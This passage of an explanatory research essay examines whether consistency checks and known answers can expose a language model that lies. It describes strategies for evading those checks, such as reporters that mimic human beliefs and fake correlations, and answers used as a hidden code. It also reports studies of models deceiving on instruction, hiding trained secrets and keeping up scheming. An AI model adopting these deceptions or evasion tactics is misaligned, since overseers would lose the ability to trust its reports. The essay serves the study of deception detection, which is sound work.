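The answers along the chain are also lies, but training may barely penalise them. If a judge later scores each forecast by its squared difference from what happened, a model that believes *p* and reports *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to its average penalty. For a model that believes 0.7, reporting 0.3 adds 0.16, while reporting 0.62 adds only 0.0064. Five answers whose errors shrink evenly from 0.4 to 0.08 add about 0.35 in total, little more than two answers with errors of 0.4. Counting false answers, as the argument from consistency does, would therefore overstate the penalty for a lie that fades out.

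The model must shift more answers when each question has many links, because the lie has to fade out in every direction. To avoid any violation with five steps, it must shift the target and every question within four links of it. That is nine questions on the ring described earlier, and as many as 8,201 on the random graph with ten links per question. Expansion alone still doesn't rule out the lie, because on a random graph of a million questions, a typical question is about six links from any given anchor, which leaves enough room for five steps.

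### Comparing distant questions directly

Comparing the two ends of the chain directly removes the liar's advantage. The overseer already has both answers, so this takes no more questions, and the score is 0.17 however gradually the answers in between change. Comparing other answers that are far apart in the chain also helps. Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 questions, 136 would score at least 0.01, but none of the 20 neighbouring pairs would.

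The overseer can also score the whole chain at once. Paleka and colleagues extend their formula to any number of equivalent questions, and it gives about 0.65 for these 21 answers. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the largest change needed in any estimate to make the whole set coherent. Here it would be 0.2, because moving every answer to 0.5 changes the first and last by that much.

Correcting each answer against the next can still leave a forecaster inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that answers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to successive paraphrases of a question. Averaging each answer with the next changes the first two to about 0.55 and 0.65, which still don't match.

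A direct comparison works only if the overseer knows how the first and last questions are related. If each rewording changes the meaning slightly, an honest model's estimates might drift too, and the two questions might not be equivalent. "A leak within a month" could gradually turn into "a leak large enough to report within three weeks". The overseer has to compare the wording of the first and last questions directly, because small changes in meaning can add up over 20 rewordings.

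### Why nobody can check everything

Checking every relation at once would expose any fade that makes the answers incoherent, but this is computationally hard in general. Andrews describes a way to find the best Dutch book in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of questions and possible outcomes. However, the number of outcomes can be enormous, because each combination of facts is a separate outcome and 50 separate yes-or-no facts can combine in about a quadrillion ways.

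The general problem, *probabilistic satisfiability*, is to decide whether the probabilities given for a set of logical statements are coherent. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete, even in some cases where the matching problem without probabilities is easy. It remains NP-complete when each statement joins at most two simple claims with "or", according to *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*.

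*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short argument for this. If every probability is 1, the problem is to decide whether all the statements can be true together, which is already NP-complete. Probabilities don't make it harder, because any coherent set of estimates can come from a fairly small number of outcomes. Finding those outcomes and their probabilities is hard, but somebody who has them can quickly prove that the estimates are coherent.

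An honest model faces the same difficulty, so it may contradict itself because it can't work out every consequence of its estimates. A liar can get around part of the problem by inventing a few possible outcomes, giving each a probability, and calculating every answer from them, which keeps the answers coherent. But if the overseer knows the right estimates for some anchor questions, the liar has to find outcomes that fit both those estimates and the lie, which can be as hard as the general problem.

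The hardness results apply to the worst case, and a computer can often solve small sets of questions completely. The overseer can also find a violation without checking everything. For example, three estimates were enough to make a Dutch book against the stock forecasts.

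## Consistent falsehoods and the need for answers known to be true

Even an overseer who could check every relation between a model's answers would learn only that the answers could all be true together. A *consistent falsehood* is a set of answers that breaks no checked relation but includes at least one false answer. The number of consistent falsehoods depends on which relations the overseer checks.

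Suppose the overseer asks 1,000 unrelated questions and the negation of each, and checks only that each question and its negation get opposite answers. A model that reverses all 2,000 true answers passes every check. The model can also reverse the answers to only some of the pairs, in any combination, so 2^1,000 different sets of answers pass.

An overseer can catch a model that reverses every answer by asking questions that join two claims with "and". For example, the overseer could ask whether function 2 in the software package both sends user data and sends none. The true answer is no, whatever the function does, but the model would answer yes.

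Other falsehoods pass consistency checks. There are 1,024 possible accounts of which of the package's ten functions send user data. All of them are logically consistent, but only one is true. A judge with no other information has no reason to prefer one account to another.

### A reporter that answers as a person would

Consistency checks might still favour the truth if telling it were the easiest way to stay consistent. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explored this idea with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the *reporter*, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it kept showing the diamond after a thief had taken it. The predictor has to account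 for the tampering to predict that picture, and the problem is to get the reporter to mention it.

People can grade the reporter only on cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe, which differs from the direct translator's answer only when that person would be fooled.

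Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters whose answers look inconsistent across different cases. Suppose two break-ins involve almost the same actions, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A human simulator would report tampering in that case and deny it in the other, and the inconsistency might make the overseer suspicious.

They also worked out a subtler check. A thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Over a certain range of actions, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. But if the actions include one harmless-looking step, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, the chance of tampering rises to 49%. The predictor's estimate reflects this, but a person who sees the step doesn't realise that it matters and still puts the chance at 1%.

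The overseer collects the reporter's answers for many cases that include this step. The diamond appears safe in about half of them. A person would find tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports tampering in about a quarter of all cases and a successful defence in another quarter. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the picture. If the two answers were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and its answers don't show the same strong tendency to exclude each other. The overseer can penalise the human simulator's tendency without knowing what happened in any particular case.

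Christiano and colleagues hoped that with enough checks of this kind, honesty would take the least work, because a dishonest reporter would have to consider a huge number of other cases the overseer might compare to avoid leaving patterns like this. They likened the reporter's position to that of separated provers.

They then described a reporter that could pass the checks anyway. It starts with the human simulator's answers and searches for pairs whose correlation would expose it. It changes those answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing what it expects the camera to show. If it pushes far enough, it can look more consistent than an honest reporter.

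Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy like this always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. People also use other principles to choose between consistent stories, such as trusting simple explanations that have worked before.

### Looking for the truth inside a model

Another approach is to ignore the model's output and look for its beliefs in its internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do this using negation alone. They wrote out questions such as "Are cats mammals?" once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and recorded the numbers the model computed internally for each version. They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that turns those numbers into a probability that the answer is true.

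If the probe gives probability *a* to the "yes" version and *b* to the "no" version, its penalty for that question is

(*a* + *b* − 1)² + min(*a*, *b*)².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term prevents the probe from outputting 50% for everything. Burns and colleagues called the method *contrast-consistent search*.

Probes trained without the correct answers were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both possible answers equally common. Probes trained with the correct answers were right 83.7% of the time.

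Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers before each question. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have confused it without encouraging it to say false things. Burns and colleagues didn't test the method on models that were lying.

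A probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same penalty as one that gets every answer right, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading of the probe was more accurate. They pointed out that conjunction could in principle show which reading is correct. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the side where the probe puts that statement is the false side.

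Complete reversal is only one way for a probe to avoid any penalty. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can also do so by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it could set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and do the opposite if it has an odd number. Both terms of the penalty would then be zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple formula could express it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

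In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes detected Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a test on a different task, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but almost half the probes still detected her opinion on the questions where those views applied.

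The consistency rule may not have contributed much to the original results. Burns and colleagues found that taking the direction in which the two versions' numbers differed most gave an accuracy of 70.1%, only about one point lower. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the wording of the answer, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is what the model knows.

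Checking more relations would probably rule out the "Banana" probe, because a word added at random won't follow the rules for "and" and "or". But it wouldn't rule out a probe that tracks Alice's opinions if those opinions are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from the opinions of a character it is simulating.

### Answers that predict one another

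Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by combining logical checks with the model's own sense of which answers belong together. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, labels a set of claims as true or false without seeing any correct labels. It gives a set of labels *D* the score

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P*(*D*) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two.

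The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of claims. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other makes the same comparison between hacking a software test and writing correct code. The logical rule requires exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The model's understanding of the word "harmless" favours the set in which honesty and correct code are labelled more harmless. The rule alone cannot distinguish that set from its complete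 reversal.

The table compares the method with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels from outside the model. Those labels were the correct answers, except in the comparison of replies, where each came from a single human annotator.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
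| Judging claims that involve common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | Not given | 79.7% | 80.5% |

People are right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, but worse at maths and coding.

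The logical checks played a limited part in this. Without them, accuracy on the misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the comparison of replies the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues concluded that predictability was the most important part of the score, and that the logical checks mainly prevented this kind of uniform labeling.

They also designed a task on which the method should fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing about poetic quality would lead a model to that rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows more generally that this method, debate and several others all favour, at least approximately, answers that are jointly likely under the original model. These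 methods succeed when the original model's probabilities closely approximate the process that generated the data.

The result on common misconceptions is encouraging because the method mostly found the truth, even though popular belief is a fairly coherent alternative. But Wen and colleagues used models straight from pretraining, before any reward could have taught them to deceive. An overseer who suspects a model of lying can't rely on that model's judgement of which answers fit together.

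### What known answers can rule out

The overseer can reduce the number of possible falsehoods by adding anchor questions, whose answers it knows to be true. For example, if the overseer reads the code and confirms that function 2 sends user data, only 512 of the 1,024 consistent accounts remain. Checking each of the other nine functions halves the number again, until only the true account remains.

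Far fewer anchors may be enough to catch a lie if the model doesn't know which questions they are. Every false account in the Hadamard code makes half the answers false, so one random anchor has a 50% chance of exposing it, and seven have a more than 99% chance. Without consistency checks, the model could lie about function 2 alone, and seven random anchors would have less than a 1% chance of including that question. A lie rarely spreads this widely among ordinary questions, and the minimum cut between a question and the anchors limits how many violations the overseer can count on.

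Anchors can't rule out a falsehood that copies what the evaluator would believe. The table shows how the two reporters would answer when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Usable as an anchor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond, and the camera shows the theft | No | No | Yes |
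| A thief took the diamond, and tampering that nobody can detect hides the theft | No | Yes | No |

A case can serve as an anchor only if the overseer knows what happened, and the human simulator answers all of those cases correctly. More anchors of the same kind wouldn't change that. A better camera would turn some of the undetectable thefts into anchors, but the simulator could then report what a person with the better camera would believe.

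The simulator's answers are also roughly as consistent as a person's beliefs. Suppose the code that sends out user data is so convoluted that a human reviewer would think it only checks for updates. A model that answers as the reviewer would can take all its cover lies from that mistaken picture of the code. It can deny that the function sends user data, deny that the buffer reaches the network call, and say that the connection is for updates.

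Mistakes in the anchors make the problem worse. If evaluators predictably mark some true answers as false, the human simulator can match their marks while an honest reporter loses points.

### An impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this result. They define an agent as honest if it always gives the answer it considers most likely. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

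- Training rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations that training covers.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that do as well as possible in the situations it covers.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would think instead of answering honestly. The proof compares a reward for true answers with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. The evaluator is always right during training, so the two rewards are identical there. An agent that aims for agreement therefore gets a perfect score, and nothing in the training method rules it out. The agent starts to give dishonest answers in situations where the evaluator is wrong.

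The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. But a companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent with the best possible score is dishonest. Both results concern questions about particular facts and assume that the agent and its developers describe the world in the same terms.

Friedl and colleagues don't discuss consistency checks. Their theorem would still apply if the checks covered only the graded questions, because an honest agent and one that copies the evaluator give the same answers there and so get the same results. But checks don't require the overseer to know the answers, so training could also penalise contradictions among answers to questions that nobody can grade. This would rule out an agent that copied the evaluator's beliefs along with their contradictions.

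A perfect score wouldn't rule out an agent that copied mistaken beliefs and removed the contradictions among them. That agent would match every known answer and pass every consistency check, so a training method that doesn't favor an honest agent over it might produce it. Consistency checks therefore solve the problem only if every consistent falsehood conflicts with at least one answer known to be true.

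The problem also depends on the assumption of indifference. If the training method favoured agents that used less computation, it could select honest agents over dishonest ones with the same score, provided that honesty required less computation.

### Does consistent lying cost more than honesty?

Honesty might take less computation, because a direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while a human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. If the overseer also compares answers across many cases, the simulator has to find and remove any suspicious patterns.

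Christiano and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this. Simulating a person takes an amount of work that depends mostly on how complicated the person's picture of the world is, but translating can take more work as the predictor grows. For example, if the predictor describes the vault atom by atom, the translator may have to examine an enormous number of atoms to decide whether the vault contains a diamond.

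The reporter might not need the whole predictor even for the part of the cheating strategy that seems to require it. To choose which correlations to fake, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, and a model only slightly better than a person's might reveal most of those errors. In one of their examples, the person's model has size *N*, the better model has size 2*N*, and the predictor has size 10^12 *N*. If computation is proportional to model size, the reporter could run the better model a million times with 1/500,000 of the computation needed to run the predictor once.

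A dishonest reporter can also reach its answer sooner than an honest one. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond untouched, and will take the real diamond later only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering succeeds, a dishonest reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. An honest reporter has to keep computing until it determines whether the thief took the diamond. A penalty on computation could therefore favour the dishonest reporter.

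The earlier result shows that it can be hard to fit a lie to known answers, but a human simulator doesn't have to search for a false story that fits them, because the beliefs of the person it simulates already do.

Some lies may take almost no work to keep consistent. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest for solutions to the problem drew 197 proposals, some of which would reward a reporter for giving answers useful to another AI model. A dishonest reporter could exploit this by choosing arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle and using them as a code. Several contestants added consistency checks to prevent this, and the organisers agreed that the checks might greatly increase the computation a code would need. But they pointed out that some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, have little connection to anything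 else, so a reporter can give any answer about them and stay consistent. An overseer can leave out questions about the moon but not the question of whether somebody tampered with the camera, which people may also be unable to settle from what they can observe.

Christiano and colleagues describe their case against consistency checks as "very far from watertight", and think that some check might still give honesty a large advantage. They also think a weaker result could be useful. Even if the easiest strategy were sometimes dishonest, it might require working out the honest answer along the way. The reporter would then contain a direct translator, which developers could try to extract.

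## Whether false answers in language models spread to related questions

In experiments, a language model that learns a false fact from many different documents usually changes its answers to related questions too, but most of those answers stay the same when researchers write the fact directly into the model's weights. Few of these experiments were designed to test consistency checking, and in many of them it is unclear whether the model was lying at all.

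### Twenty-four false facts

Changing one fact in a model should change others. If a model is changed to place a city in a different country, its answer about the city's currency should change too. Roi Cohen and colleagues studied these *ripple effects* in 2023, but most early tests checked only whether a model repeated the new fact or drew simple conclusions from it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested much more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The facts fell into four classes:

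- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries;
- earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

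The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. For *prompting*, Claude wrote 20 prompts asserting the fact, and the researchers used the most convincing one. For *weight editing*, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. For *document training*, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic texts, such as articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

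The researchers used three tests to measure how far each fact spread. In the cake example, they asked the model to do a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about a consequence, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the fact. Finally, they asked for a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

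The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim was true. In the hardest test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out the contradictions the claim caused.

| Method | Related tasks and questions | Under challenge |
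|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The falsehood spread widely | The model often gave it up |
| Weight editing | The falsehood stayed largely isolated | The falsehood did not hold |
| Document training | The falsehood spread widely | The falsehood held, except for some egregious errors |

Weight editing often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact without changing the rest, even though Slocum and colleagues turned every clause of a long description into a separate edit. Adding many rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help. So a model can give many separately installed false answers that are still inconsistent with each other.

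Training on documents produced falsehoods that were much harder to dislodge. The documents were all in English, but the model gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. A false law of gravity affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When the researchers gave a reasoning model more time to think, it switched answers partway through in at most about 10% of cases.

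The egregiously false facts were the exception. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when a text stated it. An overseer who compared those two answers would find a contradiction.

When the researchers replaced the 40,000 varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of a single description, the falsehood spread much less, though the model's direct answers hardly changed. Rewarding a model for one false answer might have a similarly narrow effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

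For each fact, the researchers also supplied several paragraphs of background, supporting arguments and possible consequences, partly because a false fact doesn't determine what else would change. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. A liar has to make such choices alone, but these models could learn many of them from the documents. The tests also scored each answer separately, so a high score doesn't mean that the answers would pass a consistency check when taken together.

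### Implanted beliefs and pretence

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F isn't lying when it says so. Its related answers change because its beliefs have changed, and it has no lie to cover up. The results for document training therefore show how a mistake spreads, but they can't establish that a lying model would tell further lies to cover the first.

The condition closest to a lie was a variation on prompting, in which Slocum and colleagues gave the model a description, said it was false, and told the model to answer as if it were true. The model did this well on direct questions, but much less well when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

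This is weak evidence that a lie would collapse under questioning. A model that dropped the pretence may have been obeying the instruction to scrutinise, which required it to say what it believed. A model with its own reason to lie could ignore that instruction. The four-turn argument is closer to what an overseer would do, but the prompts in that test were written to persuade the model that the fact was true, so when it gave way, it may have been changing its mind.

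A further experiment shows that a model can learn to maintain a falsehood without coming to believe it. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend. When they removed the instruction, the model went back to giving true answers. Putting a warning at the top of each training document that its contents were false had little effect on whether the model learned the falsehoods, except for the egregious ones.

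### A second question after the lie

In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues told models to mislead the user and keep their story consistent. They asked 600 questions, split equally between trivia, translation and mathematics. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the same model answered correctly without the instruction.

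After each lie, the researchers had the model write about something unrelated and then asked a follow-up question. For trivia, this was a rewording of the original question. For mathematics and translation, it was a new question that built on the false answer, so the model had to work out what would follow from its lie. The results in the table are for instructions given in the system prompt, which an application's developer normally writes. The exception is o1-preview, which received the instruction in the user's message. The last column is the number of consistent second lies divided by the number of first lies.

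| Model | First lies | Lied again | Second lie matched the first | Share of lies kept up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 383 | 349 | 263 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 309 | 226 | 198 | 64% |
| o1-preview | 178 | 83 | 50 | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 543 | 46 | 24 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 463 | 34 | 16 | 3% |

Llama and Gemini lied readily the first time and then mostly told the truth. This may be because they forgot the instruction during the unrelated task, rather than because the follow-up question caught them out. The results for o1 are more relevant, but its 69% is for a single follow-up, and multiplying that figure by itself for each further question would probably understate how often o1 could keep up a longer story.

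The model could also look back at its first lie in the conversation, which made the task easier than the separate questioning described earlier. These models all date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even then, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that once o1 had started scheming, it kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions, according to the abstract quoted in *AIs Will Increasingly Attempt Shenanigans*.

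### Models trained to lie about one thing

Training can also confine false answers to one subject. Vaugrante and colleagues trained models on 1,500 questions and answers about geography, history, science, music and films, with false answers in only one of the five subjects. GPT-4o then gave false answers to about 65% of new questions on that subject and 3% of questions on the others. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 92% and 5%.

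These falsehoods spread to questions on similar subjects, even though logic doesn't require it. For example, a model can say that Leonardo DiCaprio played Forrest Gump without having to give a false answer about Mulan. Training allows a model only a limited amount of error, and a model that lies like this wastes much of it on lies that don't support any other lie. It may also still contradict itself where it needed a cover lie.

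In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. On new questions where the right answer depended on gender, it did about as well as a model without this training that was told the user's gender. When asked directly for the user's gender, it said it had no information.

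Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built similar models that reason in writing before they answer. They asked one to translate into French a sentence saying that the user had gone to a bakery and was pleased with the trip. It used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When they asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, and then it denied knowing. In situations unlike those in training, the hidden belief surfaced 60% of the time in models based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% in those based on Qwen 3.6. Those figures count the written reasoning as well as the answers, so an overseer who saw only the answers would catch fewer cases.

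Here each model lies about one question but answers related ones truthfully, which is what a consistency check requires. But the researchers created this pattern by training each model both to use the secret and to deny it. If they had also rewarded gender-neutral French, the training might have removed the giveaway. The overseer would also have to think of asking for a translation, and would need to see a pattern of feminine endings, because a single one could be just a guess.

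### Falsehoods on politically censored topics

Some models give false answers without researchers training them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers wrote 960 questions and, from those Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, kept 90 for the main test.

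Asking the same question again was the simplest check, and it often worked. For example, the Qwen models usually gave false answers about the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally gave true ones. This is partly because the researchers preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused.

The models had learned facts that their answers left out. Ten answers to each question from a smaller Qwen model included 26% of the relevant facts. The researchers then trained it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, which couldn't have taught it the missing facts, and the figure rose to 73%.

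Casademunt and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own answers. When they presented an answer as another model's work, the censored model spotted falsehoods almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. Asking for a confession in the same conversation was less reliable. The larger Qwen model tended to confess to faults even in truthful answers, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An overseer would therefore learn more by asking a fresh copy that wasn't told whose answer it was judging than by asking for a confession.

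These models readily contradict themselves, probably because their training did little to discourage it. Their developers trained them to avoid certain statements, but nothing suggests that the developers also trained them to stay consistent when someone asks in an unusual way.

### Questions unrelated to the lie

A lie might also affect answers that have no logical connection to it. In 2023, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed asking a model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspect answer. A simple classifier then uses how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each question to judge whether the suspect answer was a lie. The method relies on models answering in a recognisably different way when they lie, not on contradictions between their answers.

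Cooney and colleagues tested this method and one of their own, in which they ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read its internal activity as it answers. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.50. The table gives the medians.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
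|---|---|---|
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Internal activity when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Training doesn't account for all of the low scores. When the researchers told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, instead of training it to, asking it unrelated questions still detected the lie little better than chance, so that method seems to miss this kind of lie whether or not the model was trained to tell it. The other detector scored 0.85 on the same test, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training.

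Implanted facts can leak into unrelated answers too. In early versions of document training, Slocum and colleagues found that a model with a false belief about a drug for the disease ALS brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and a special marker to the start of each synthetic document greatly reduced this. The model still often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, apparently because the synthetic documents kept describing the fact as surprising.

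### Establishing that a model lied

Researchers have no direct way to check what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on *strategic* deception, where a model tries to achieve an outcome by making somebody believe something false, and describe three ways of mistaking something else for it.

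A language model may give a false answer without intending to deceive. The answer may be a reflex, much as a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice may likewise have no aim of misleading Alice. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also apparently change what a model takes to be true, in which case an answer that contradicts an earlier one may be sincere.

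The false answers in the results above may have different causes. The models that gave false answers on one subject may have learned a reflex, which wouldn't produce cover lies because it doesn't involve tracking what the user might find out. Their inconsistency would then be weak evidence of how a strategic liar behaves. The models that kept up a story for a second question were following an instruction to deceive. The models that gave up a prompted falsehood may have believed it for a while.

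Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to see whether the behaviour changes with it. A dog's owner, for instance, could look sceptical and see whether the dog keeps whining. An experimenter could test cover lies the same way, by telling a model in some conversations that the overseer will ask related questions and in others that nobody will. A strategic liar would have reason to prepare more cover lies when it expects questions, whereas reflexive lying should be the same in both cases.

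Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained one very small model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to give only wrong answers. The two gave identical false answers, so the answers alone could not show that only the first model had learned the true ones. A measure of the complexity of their internal activity was more than twice as high for the first model.

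Cooney and colleagues point out that to confirm a model is lying, researchers must catch it revealing its real belief somewhere. Their experiments therefore leave out any lie that the model maintains everywhere, which is the kind an overseer would find hardest to detect. As a result, a collection of confirmed lies will make lies seem to leave contradictions more often than they do.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses only multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then add an answer key that makes the model switch, and ask whether it would have given the new answer without the key. The ten earlier answers show that a yes is false, but nothing in that conversation does. The test therefore includes only cases that comparing separate conversations would expose. Even then, the model may be sincerely wrong about what it would have done.

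Contradictions between answers to hard and easy questions are even more ambiguous. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of made-up people and who could contact whom, then asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Later in the same conversation, they asked a simpler question about part of the same problem. They treated a wrong answer to the hard question and a right answer to the easy one as a possible sign of deception. For most models, this happened more often as the problems got harder.

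Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that guesses because it can't solve the hard question would produce the same pattern. They therefore also measured whether the model's errors leaned in one direction, and took the two signs together as strong evidence of deception. But an honest model could show both signs if it tended to assume that a long chain was complete whenever it lost track of it. It would repeat the same mistake on hard questions and get the easy ones right.

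## How often honest language models contradict themselves

An overseer can't conclude much from a contradiction between two answers without knowing how often a model that isn't lying would contradict itself. This rate, called the *noise floor*, ranges from about 1% to about half of checks in recent tests, depending on the model and how the researchers asked.

Nobody has confirmed that a model was sincere and then measured how often it contradicted itself. The tests described here gave the models no obvious reason to lie, but none of them established what the models believed. If some of the contradictions came from lies, honest models contradict themselves less often than the figures suggest.

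### Chess engines, forecasts and bail decisions

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues showed that a system can be far better than people at a task and still contradict itself. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, rotated and reflected each board, and compared the ratings, which should have been identical. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, by more than 0.25 for 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. These differences are almost certainly honest mistakes, since a chess engine has nobody to deceive.

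The rate also depended on the check. When a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it, but Leela's two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases. Swapping the White and Black pieces changed the rating by that much in only 0.4% of cases.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut its contradictions to between a seventh and a third of the original number. But a program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many of the larger contradictions as random sampling did. An overseer who looks for contradictions will therefore find more of them in an honest model than an overseer who picks questions at random.

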